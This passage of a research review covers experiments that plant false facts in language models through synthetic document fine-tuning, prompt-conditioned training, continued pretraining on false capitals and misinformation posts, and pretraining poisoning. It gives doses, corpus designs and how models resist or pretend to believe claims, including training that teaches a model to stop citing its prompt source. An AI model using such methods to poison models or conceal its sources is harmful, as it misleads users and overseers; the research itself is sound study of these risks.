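Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began adopting the claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, they usually gave the corpus version when asked directly about subtle and before-cutoff claims. Adoption of egregious claims kept rising beyond that, as did scores on the comparison test. One document may state the claim several times, so the number of documents is not the number of exposures, which complicates comparing doses across studies.

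Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using a larger set for the more plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. When the researchers replaced 40,000 documents about "ignore" comments with 2,000 documents shown 20 times each, adoption on open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

They also kept the total at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions the language model received for writing the documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same world description. More varied instructions made little difference on direct questions but greatly increased how often the models used the claim in other tasks. Hubble's results with paraphrased biographies were consistent with this.

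Two models can therefore give the same answer to a direct question and still differ greatly. A model trained on paraphrases and one trained on varied documents may both answer "450°F" but give different advice about running a bakery.

### Apparent authority and explicit warnings

Slocum and colleagues began with poor drafts of the documents, some containing placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and improved one quality at a time. Adoption of the claim rose considerably when the documents were more consistent with the world description or stated the claim more directly, but much less when they were more realistic.

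Apparent authority had little effect either. The researchers rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented or absent, and adoption of the claim stayed the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The result seems to conflict with the experiments in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, where models absorbed more from sources that agreed with the rest of their training data. But the SDF documents in any one run all supported the same claim, so the test can't show which source a model would follow if a respected institution and an anonymous page disagreed.

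Slocum and colleagues tested warnings by putting a sentence at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were untrue. Both warnings made models less likely to adopt egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models could easily tell that these documents were untrustworthy, so they either failed to use this ability during training or learned the claims despite it.

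Labeling did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a list of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer gave the false version. They suggest that this kind of training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, though they did not test this explanation by examining the model's internals.

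Knowing about synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) did not make a model less likely to adopt the false claims. Before planting the claims, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the article on SDF by Wang and colleagues.

### Why basic facts resist

A claim's plausibility to the model before training predicted how well SDF worked. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by giving the unaltered model two-option questions and recording the probability it gave to the false answer. Across the 24 claims, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in adoption on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted adoption less well.

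The models' belief in egregious claims was weaker on almost every test. Instilling these claims took more documents and more variety, and warnings made the models less likely to adopt them. The models often used such a claim to answer an open question, then rejected it when they read the true and false descriptions of the world side by side. They also found the error more often when researchers showed them a text containing the claim and said another model had written it.

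This kind of resistance could come from how often the model has seen the true claim or from how well that claim fits its other knowledge. A model gives an inverse cube law a low probability partly because so many texts state the inverse square law, and perhaps also because the inverse square law fits everything else it has learned about orbits and tides. The unaltered model's probability combines both influences, so the plausibility result can't separate them. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to control how often the true claim appears during pretraining.

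### Do the tests measure belief?

A model might repeat the false claim because it is pretending to believe it. An independent replication of part of the experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that this objection is serious. Fine-tuning on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly produced scores broadly similar to the original scores for egregious claims. But an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four direct probes when a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true, and close to 100% when the prompt also tried to push it toward the truth.

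High scores on these tests therefore don't prove that a model believes the false claim. The comparison is not entirely fair to SDF, because a fine-tuned model isn't told to pretend during testing. Training could still have taught it to act as if it had been.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a "pretend" prompt. The prompted model scored well on direct questions but, unlike the SDF models, poorly when also told to scrutinize its answers. This differs from the replication's near-perfect scores. Prompt wording and the choice of claims may explain the difference, but the mismatch suggests that telling a model to doubt itself is not a dependable way to detect pretense.

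Stronger evidence came from situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. Developers train models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending has a reason to stop. In these situations, the pretending model gave the corpus version much less often than the SDF model did, for both subtle and before-cutoff claims. The independent replication tried a similar test with a claim about drinking bleach, but the result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model had not learned the claim well.

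Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a planted falsehood passes only if the model still can't tell it from true facts after being fine-tuned to do so. The adversarial probes are a milder version of this test, and most planted claims failed even those.

Two models can agree on a planted false claim without believing it, because models that only pretend to believe it will still give the same false answer to a direct question. Pretense is more likely than belief to break down when users challenge the models or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, so the difference would show in those situations.

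### False facts placed in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They call this *prompt-conditioned SDF*.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about more than a thousand claims, putting the relevant claim in the prompt before each document. Then they tested it with claims it had never trained on. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. The unaltered model met this standard on 9% of simple questions. In a separate series of runs, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000.

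For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim. On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, prompt-conditioned SDF came close to ordinary SDF, except for claims about events after the cutoff. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt much more often. It also kept the claim less often than ordinary SDF after a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim.

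The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through a model into the words they point toward, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the unaltered model processed a false claim. They also appeared in ordinary SDF models, except when a model processed the one claim it had been trained on. In the prompt-conditioned model, a false claim in the marked part of the prompt produced about as few of these words as a true one.

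Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. This raised the model's scores on several tests. They caution that the training may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt, because the reward was nearly the same as their main measure of belief.

These results make the pretense problem harder to dismiss. The prompt-conditioned model had never trained on documents about the test claims, yet it often answered as if it had. Training can therefore give a model a general habit of presenting claims it is given as established knowledge, and a few direct questions would not show whether a model has this habit or has learned the claim.

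### How this differs from pretraining on altered text

Fine-tuning a finished model on a false claim differs from pretraining a model on an altered corpus. In the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the training documents supported a single claim, whereas the planted facts in Bordt and Pawelczyk's pretraining run made up 0.012% of the tokens. The SDF documents were also consistent with one another. The ordinary web pages in the training set may have contained a few true statements about the subject, but nothing ensured that they did.

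SDF also comes at the end of training, so the planted text's effect has little time to fade, whereas the effect of early texts in Hubble and the OLMo 2 twin run faded as training continued. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SDF models further on unrelated math problems and saw no loss of the planted claims, but this is a much smaller test than full post-training.

Concentrated training also has side effects. When Slocum and colleagues used SDF without the added web pages, they could detect the subject of the planted claim in a model's activations even while it processed unrelated web text. Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF models became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones. A model with this weakness may accept a false claim more readily than one that met the same claim during pretraining.

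The main difference is probably not that the text is machine-written. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real articles about true events after the model's training cutoff. With the same number of tokens, both taught the model these events roughly equally well, although the model had no competing version of them to unlearn.

SDF therefore shows that a large amount of consistent text can replace a world version a model has already learned, at least on direct questions. It doesn't show how large a share of pretraining data would have the same effect. The method also worked on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models adopted the claims at least as much as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues did not measure how often these models agreed with one another, but an experiment that taught eight models the same false capitals comes closer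 to doing so.

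## The same false capitals taught to eight models

If shared text can explain why models agree, teaching the same falsehood to models from different developers should make them agree on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, came close to testing this. They taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then tested whether they preferred the false capital and whether they acted on it. The eight were four Qwen models from Alibaba, two Llama models from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google, and Kimi-Linear from Moonshot AI. Kimi-Linear has 48 billion parameters, and the rest have between 0.5 and 9 billion.

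### Matching the true and false corpora row by row

Tian and Rizoiu wrote two versions of a corpus of short statements and used them for continued pretraining. Where the altered model's corpus has the row "The capital of France is Berlin", the control model's corpus has Paris instead. The number and order of rows, sentence templates, training schedule and random seed are the same for both models. Token counts can differ slightly because some city names take more tokens than others.

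The researchers describe the corpus in most detail for the two smallest Qwen models. Both versions contained 465 true statements about each of 43 capitals. For each of 11 countries, the researchers added 1,000 more statements, which were false in one version and true in the other. The altered models therefore trained on about two false statements for every true one about those countries. Training went through the corpus three times, so the models had 3,000 exposures to the added statements for each country.

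The false statements made up about 35% of all tokens, nearly 3,000 times the share that the planted facts had in Bordt and Pawelczyk's pretraining run. Like the SDF experiments, this one therefore provides little evidence about rare errors on the web.

In a separate pair of runs, Tian and Rizoiu taught one copy of Qwen3.5-9B that Spain's capital is Beijing and trained another on true statements as a control. The first copy scored 4.4 percentage points lower than the original model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 0.3 points lower than the control. Comparing it with the control shows that nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood.

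### The direct probe

For each country, the direct probe uses five sentence openings, including a simple statement and a geography note. It compares the probability the model gives to the true capital and the planted one as endings, averaging over tokens so that long names are not at a disadvantage. The higher-scoring city counts as the model's choice.

This measures which of two named cities the model prefers, not how often it would write the false one. A model could prefer Berlin to Paris and still be more likely to continue with a third city, or with something other than a city. The preference can also be slight. In a separate series of runs with the two smallest Qwen models, Tian and Rizoiu scored the preference from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal support for both cities. With 1,000 false statements per country, the average was 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger.

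### Guess the Capital

To test whether models act on the false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu designed a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the planted one and six others. A fixed program has to pick a country's capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The model never sees the whole board, and its training data contains nothing about the game.

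Each city has a code of seven binary digits, one for each question. A question names the four cities whose code has a 1 in that position. For each question, the program compares the model's support for "true" and "false", then asks the same about the other four cities:

support for group S = log-probability of "true" − log-probability of "false"

answer = yes if support for the four named cities ≥ support for the other four

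Comparing the two groups cancels out any general tendency to say "true". The program then picks the city whose code differs from the seven answers in the fewest positions, and breaks ties by how strongly the model favored each answer.

Any two codes differ in exactly four positions, so the program can correct one wrong answer. Four of the seven questions therefore put Paris and Berlin in different groups. Berlin can beat Paris only if at least three of those four answers favor Berlin, or if two do and Berlin wins the tie-break. The other three questions put both cities in the same group, so they can't affect which of the two scores higher.

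In more open tests, someone has to judge which version of a fact an answer follows. For example, when Sutradhar and Roger tested the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada, one task was to plan an itinerary for a visit to the capital. The game's fixed rule avoids this problem because the program's choice can change only if the model's answers change.

### High adoption on the probe, low adoption in the game

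The table gives the results with 1,000 added statements per country, averaged over five seeds. "False" and "true" refer to the city chosen.

| Model | Direct probe: false, altered model | Game: false, control | Game: false, altered model | Game: true, control | Game: true, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
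| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

On the direct probe, every altered model preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, the false capital won on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards. The adoption effect in the game was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points relative to the controls. Quadrupling the number of false statements to 4,000 raised this effect in all six models that Tian and Rizoiu tested with that many statements, but the false capital still won on less than a fifth of boards.

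Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between training runs. To check this for the two smallest Qwen models, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second control on the same true corpus with a different seed. They measured the share of boards on which a control chose the true capital and the altered model chose the false one, then subtracted the average rate of the same change between the two controls. This left 8.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger, so variation between runs does not explain the effect.

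### How much two models must share

Adoption rates this high put a lower limit on how often two models share a falsehood. Suppose that one model prefers the planted capital on a share p of the probes, and another does so on a share q of the same probes. The first fails to adopt it on 1 − p of them and the second on 1 − q. At worst, these failures never coincide, which leaves:

shared adoption ≥ 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) = p + q − 1

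Llama-3.1-8B prefers the planted capital on 99.4% of probes and Gemma-2-9B on 98.6%, so both must prefer it on at least 98.0%. The lowest such limit for any pair in the table is 92.2%, for Llama-3.2-3B and Kimi-Linear. The failures of all eight models add up to 13.0%, so all eight prefer the planted capital on at least 87.0% of probes. These limits hold whether or not the models' errors are independent.

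The figures above hold only if the models received the same false capitals and answered the same probes. Tian and Rizoiu do not report that all eight did. In their detailed runs with the two smallest Qwen models, the false capital assigned to each country changed with the seed. If two models had learned different false capitals for every country, such as Berlin and Rome for France, both could have adoption rates near 100% and never give the same false answer.

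A smaller study by Tian and Rizoiu does meet the condition. They taught Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B the same 12 false capitals, presenting each one 128 times. The false capitals formed a cycle, so each one was the true capital of another country on the list, and every city appeared equally often in the true and false corpora. On the direct probe, both altered models preferred the false capital for all 12 countries, while both controls always preferred the true one.

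By these counts, the two altered models agree on all 12 capitals, as do the two controls. An altered model and a control agree on none, even if both started from the same model. On this probe, the training text completely determined which models agreed. The result is clear, but it comes from only one run per condition and 12 facts.

In the game, the same two models agreed on the false capital far less often. It won on 3 of 300 boards for altered Llama and 26 of 300 for altered Gemma, so they could have agreed on it at most 3 times. The true capital won on 272 boards for Llama and 205 for Gemma. If both models played the same boards, they agreed on the true capital on at least 177.

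### Agreement in written answers

The two models' written answers fell between these extremes and depended on the wording of the request. When Tian and Rizoiu asked for one factual sentence, each altered model asserted the false capital for 11 of the 12 countries, so both did so for at least 10 of the same countries. When they asked for the city's name, altered Gemma gave the false capital for all 12 countries and altered Llama for 6. These counts include answers in full sentences. If only answers consisting of the city's name are counted, the totals are 11 for Gemma and 1 for Llama.

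Tian and Rizoiu taught the same 12 false capitals to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which responded differently. It gave the false capital for 11 countries when asked for the city but described all 12 correctly when asked for a sentence. On the sentence request, it could have agreed with the altered Llama on at most one country, although both had learned from the same false statements. This does not show that model families differ in general, because Qwen was prompted to continue plain text while the other two models answered in a chat format.

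The written answers also did not always match the scores for the two candidate cities. Altered Llama asserted a false capital 17 times across the two requests, and in 10 of these cases the true capital scored higher on the same prompt. Comparing the candidates' scores can therefore miss falsehoods that a model would write. None of the three models asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher.

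### Why the false capitals had less effect in the game

After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model chose the false capital over the true one in every direct comparison, and chose it from eight candidates 94.5% of the time. When a single yes-or-no question put the two cities in different groups, the model's answer favored the false capital on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. After the program combined the answers to all seven questions, the false capital won on 21.3% of boards. Most of the drop therefore came before this step, when the model had to use the false claim in a form absent from its training data.

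The 465 true statements left in the altered corpus do not seem to be the main reason. In single runs of the two smallest Qwen models without those statements, moves from the true to the false capital still exceeded ordinary variation by only 4.2 and 1.5 percentage points.

Models also have trouble using newly learned facts that don't contradict what they already knew. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on unfamiliar facts about biomedicine and academic research. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two of them together. They then copied a model's internal representation of the subject from one layer to another within the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the chained questions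 rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The researchers propose that fine-tuning stores facts in layers where the model can use them for direct recall but not reliably for reasoning.

The same difficulty applies to a false capital, and the model can also still use the true one. Seven of the eight altered models still chose the true capital on more than 60% of boards, so most choices in the game followed what the models had learned before the experiment.

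The false capital affected a model's answers more once the model had written it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency of a country's capital city, either directly or after naming the city. One altered Qwen model gave the Chilean peso when asked directly about Chile, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Over 231 such questions about currencies and continents, three altered models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly. Only four prompts passed all of the researchers' checks that the models knew the necessary facts, so the results show that writing the false capital can change the next answer, but not how often this happens.

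The training text used only five sentence templates, so it may also have lacked the variety that helped models use planted claims in the SDF experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

### Facts that pass the probe

False statements can affect a model's choices even when it still answers the direct probe correctly. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still preferred the true capital on that probe in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. The smaller model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, 26 of which came from those 15 cases. For the larger model, 12 of 18 such moves came from its 15 cases. Averaged over the two controls, the same cases produced only 3 such moves in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger.

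The probe records only which city scores higher, so it misses large changes in the difference between the scores. In the smaller model, the true capital's lead fell from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15 in the cases that passed, and from 16.4 to -0.30 in the cases that failed. The lead fell by almost the same amount in both groups and ended close to zero.

False training also caused errors that did not involve the false capital. Gemma-2-9B chose the true capital 26.4 percentage points less often than its control, but chose the false one only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the drop came from boards where it chose other cities. This can happen when some answers favor Paris and others favor Berlin, because the closest code can then belong to a third city. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the true and false capitals, but rose slightly on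 questions that put them together. This fits a conflict between two versions of the fact. In the smaller study, Gemma got worse at both kinds of question, which looks more like general damage to its ability to answer.

Two models that learned the same falsehood could therefore agree on it when asked directly but disagree more than they did before when they have to use it, because their mixed answers lead to different wrong cities.

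### Correcting the false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to undo the change. Further training on unrelated text did not help. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the researchers had introduced the falsehoods.

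One study replaced every true statement about the target countries in the training data with a false one. After 2,048 updates on the true statements, the altered models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, they found it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. They had found it on more than 80% of boards before the correction, and controls given the same correction still found it on 88.4%.

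The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the falsehood had not survived in hidden form. They had mostly lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, saying "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct. In a direct probe, these models would agree almost perfectly with their controls, although their answers in the game had little in common.

This result comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters and may not generalize. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, corrected models still found the true capital on 82.7% of boards, and they did better than controls in some runs and worse in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, correction also damaged the controls' play, so the loss can't be attributed to the earlier false statements.

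### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false story that circulated on Facebook in January 2020, during severe bushfires in Australia. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, 24 of whom were charged over deliberately lit fires.

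The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. One control received corrected versions of the posts and another received neutral text. They trained three models for each condition and gave each model 12 prompts that asked for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires.

The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected control and 1 of 36 for the neutral one. The adoption effect is 33 percentage points relative to the corrected control and 39 relative to the neutral one. The number of assertions ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers across seeds. Of the 15 assertions, 13 came in response to prompts that did not mention arson.

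Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13 or 133. An agreement rate that compared exact figures would count these answers as disagreeing, although the models had learned the same false story.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led the models to falsely assert arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the number as 24, and in 67% when they gave it as 183. Passages that described charges never led to this error, even with the number 183. The models learned the false claim of arrests from the wording, and could learn or lose the number independently.

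Decisions based on the number did not become more accurate when the models gave the exact figure less often. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models trained on the Facebook posts how many people faced charges for deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. Later in training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Many of the models now answered 133. The neutral and corrected controls ended with 68 and 48 errors, so a large share of the errors did not depend on the false posts.

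### The eight models' shared past

All eight models had finished pretraining before the experiment began, which is the main limitation for explaining why models agree. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the web text in large models' training data often overlaps, and half of these eight models came from one developer.

This overlap probably didn't cause the false answers, because ordinary web text very rarely names Berlin as the capital of France. It may have made the models respond similarly to the new statements. The overlap is a greater problem for interpreting the models' return to mostly true capitals in the game, because the experiment can't separate the effect of shared pages from the effect of truth.

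That would require pretraining models separately on different text, with the same false facts planted in each corpus. No published study appears to have measured agreement between such models.

The closest older study on planting false answers is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 0.1% of the tokens were planted dialogues that gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, or favored one product over another in 50 pairs. The planted answers became more likely relative to the alternatives, and the effect persisted through post-training. Zhang and colleagues report how far each model moved from its control, but not how often two models chose the same answer. The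 product pairs would suit that measurement because they picked the favored product at random. But the ordinary text for all five models came from the same collection.

Separately pretrained models produce more similar output when they share a corpus. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 general-knowledge prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They measured similarity as the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on either, minus the overlap expected when the two models get different prompts. Pythia models, trained on a public corpus called the Pile, scored 0.35 against models that the company Cerebras had trained on the same corpus with a different tokenizer and training recipe, and 0.43 against RWKV models, which also trained on the Pile but have a different kind of architecture. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged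 0.15.

Knowing the same true answers does not seem to explain all of this similarity. Two Pythia models already scored 0.25 after less than 1% of their training, when the right answer was among the 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. But the two models also shared a training recipe, and models with similar lists of likely tokens can still give different answers. Wu and colleagues planted no facts, so their comparison can't show whether every model trained on the shared corpus would have learned a falsehood in it.

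## Raising the share of false statements about known facts

Web text contains both true and false statements about many well-known facts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (*Layer of Truth*, 2026) varied the balance between them to see when a model's answers change. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on texts about a small set of facts. Depending on the run, 10%, 50%, 90% or all of these texts contained a false answer. Unlike the token share, this *false share* is measured only among statements about the same facts.

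### Paired facts in five styles

Each item has a question, a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, or 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. The researchers started from a published set of general-knowledge questions and added items on mathematics, chemistry and translation. They used GPT-5 to generate the false answers, then checked them by hand.

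The training texts imitated social media, encyclopedias, news reports, forums and academic writing. The researchers tested each question in ten formats, including multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false. The full collection covers 212 facts, but the researchers trained models on only 52 to limit computation. Each run lasted about 12,000 updates with four sequences per update, or roughly 900 sequences per fact. Even at a false share of 0.1, a model trained on about 90 false texts per fact.

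Some of these texts don't really contradict the truth. One question asks for the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, with "puck" as the true answer and "ball" as the false one. Two of the published sample texts are about street hockey, which people play with a ball. A model could learn from them without changing what it had learned about ice hockey.

### Scoring the two answers

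The main measure compares the model's probabilities for the two answers:

score = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

Suppose a model is asked for the square root of 49. Before the extra training, it gives "7" a probability of 0.60 and the false answer "8" a probability of 0.03, so the score is log 0.60 − log 0.03 = 3.00. After training, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.40, and the score is −1.39. A negative score means the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

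Churina and colleagues score answers of several tokens by adding the tokens' log-probabilities, whereas Tian and Rizoiu averaged them in the false-capitals experiments. Adding puts longer answers at a disadvantage, so a long false answer may need more training to overtake a short true one.

The researchers also had the models write answers, then sorted the answers into true, false and ambiguous. An answer was ambiguous if it matched neither version.

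### Adoption at each false share

The table shows the percentage of written answers that were false across the four model sizes. The last column shows the 3-billion-parameter model's average score at the end of training, calculated from the first token of each answer.

| False share | False written answers | Average first-token score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
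| 0.9 | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | −7.3 |

The highest adoption rate was about 64%, in the largest model. According to the paper's abstract, making 50% to 100% of the statements false changes more than 55% of responses, but only the two highest shares had that effect.

At a false share of 0.5, the models were trained on equal numbers of true and false texts. Fewer than a third of their answers were false, but another 25% to 35% were typically ambiguous, so the false version made up between 36% and 51% of the answers that gave one version or the other. The average first-token score even favored the false answer. Equal numbers of new statements thus brought the two versions close to even, although the models had already learned the true one in their original pretraining.

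Some of the ambiguity was present before the extra training, so the false texts did not cause it. One model had already answered "no" when asked whether the hockey object is a puck, and gave the answer as 42 when asked for a structured reply. A control trained only on true texts would show how much ambiguity the training itself causes. Churina and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter control without false texts, but report only its results on general tests.

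Those results also bear on the paper's claim that the false statements damaged everyday reasoning. On HellaSwag, the altered models of this size scored 12 to 16 percentage points below the original model on average. The control had lost 15 to 17 points by its later checkpoints. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from long training on a narrow set of texts. The damage also makes the adoption rates harder to interpret, because a model that answers badly in general may give fewer true answers for reasons unrelated to the false statements.

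### Sudden changes and differences between facts

During training, the share of facts with a negative score stayed level for long stretches and then rose quickly. When all the texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 updates. Churina and colleagues say this is about 100,000 tokens, but their batch settings imply about a million.

They suggest that a false answer stays latent until the number of exposures reaches a threshold. Counting negative scores can't establish this, because a score that falls steadily from 3.00 to −1.39 also changes sign at a single point. If many facts start with similar scores, they will cross zero at about the same time. Tian and Rizoiu saw large hidden changes of this kind in the false-capitals experiments.

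The same few facts were consistently among the most and least affected across model sizes, learning rates and shares of false statements. Churina and colleagues report that concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialized or time-specific ones. This seems to conflict with the SDF experiments by Slocum and colleagues, where claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to instill, though Churina and colleagues chose false answers that were plausible.

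These differences between facts affect how often models would share an error. Two models that each give the false answer to 30% of questions would both give it on 9% if their errors were unrelated, and on up to 30% if the same facts changed in both. The recurring items point toward 30%, but all the models came from one developer and probably shared much of their earlier training data.

### Late layers and partial reversal

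The researchers used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to find where in the network the false answer appeared. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the shift toward false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36 when at least half of the texts were false. The layer varied by fact. "Tiger" overtook "cheetah" as the model's answer for the fastest animal only after layer 26, while "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9.

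This is weak evidence that the false facts are stored in the late layers. The average score was close to zero in the middle layers even early in training, so the lens may reveal little about either answer until the activations are close to the output.

The researchers then tried *activation patching*. They ran the same prompt through a clean model and an altered one, then copied the clean model's activations at the end of the prompt into one layer of the altered model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the upper layers. This result doesn't show that the altered model still contained the true answer, because the copied activations may have supplied it.

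Churina and colleagues conclude that strongly planted answers are harder to reverse, but their results suggest the opposite. Facts with lower scores before patching tended to gain more from it, with correlations of −0.58 and −0.74 between score and gain.

### Asking the same questions in Russian

All the training texts were in English. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer true answers as training continued. But while English answers increasingly matched the planted falsehood, more of the Russian answers matched neither the truth nor the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues found no such gap between languages, but they used a much larger model and a different kind of training text.

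Two altered models could therefore agree on a falsehood in English and disagree in Russian without either having returned to the truth.

### Why training only on the target facts differs from training on the web

Every text in this experiment was about one of the 52 facts. On the web, 10% of the statements about a fact may also be false, but all the statements about it make up a tiny part of the corpus, and the model has to learn them alongside everything else.

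In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can fail to learn facts when they are mixed with too much other text. They mixed biographies of invented people with web text and trained models from scratch. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the mixture. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still close to zero even after the researchers extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

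Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever reduces the prediction error most. If the model is small and each biography is rare, learning common patterns in web text reduces the error more than learning the biographies. Larger models reached the threshold at smaller shares. Using fewer biographies, so that each one appeared more often, also helped.

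The 30% threshold applies to a very large set of facts in a very small model and is not a minimum for planting a single claim. In Hubble, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognize biographies from 64 copies, even though all the planted texts together made up less than 0.1% of the tokens. But the threshold does mean that the effect of a false share of 0.5 in a corpus about 52 facts can't predict the effect of the same share in a web corpus, because the balance between true and false statements hardly matters if they are too rare for the model to learn from.

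The form of later training text also affects whether a model keeps an older fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching a model one fact and then ten others. The model answered questions about the first fact correctly 8% to 9% of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% of the time when they came as varied examples. Web text is highly varied, so it may displace a known fact less than a narrow corpus does.

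### Style and spelling when the counts are equal

When a corpus states two versions of a fact equally often, what the model has already learned may determine which one it favors. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) measured how strongly new claims conflicted with a model's existing preferences. This measure separated false claims about known facts from true new facts fairly well (0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did no better than chance (0.49) on false claims about invented people, because the model had no earlier answer for them to contradict. Consistency among the false statements may also matter, since *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* raises the possibility that models fail to filter out internally consistent errors.

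The source or style of a text could also affect which version of a fact a model prefers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with 1,000 invented people, so that the model's earlier knowledge could not favor either version. They gave each person two conflicting sets of details, such as different birthplaces and employers. Five texts in one style stated the first version, and five in another style stated the second. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all of them, they measured how often it gave a higher probability to the version from the first style, with 50% meaning no preference.

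| First style compared with second | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
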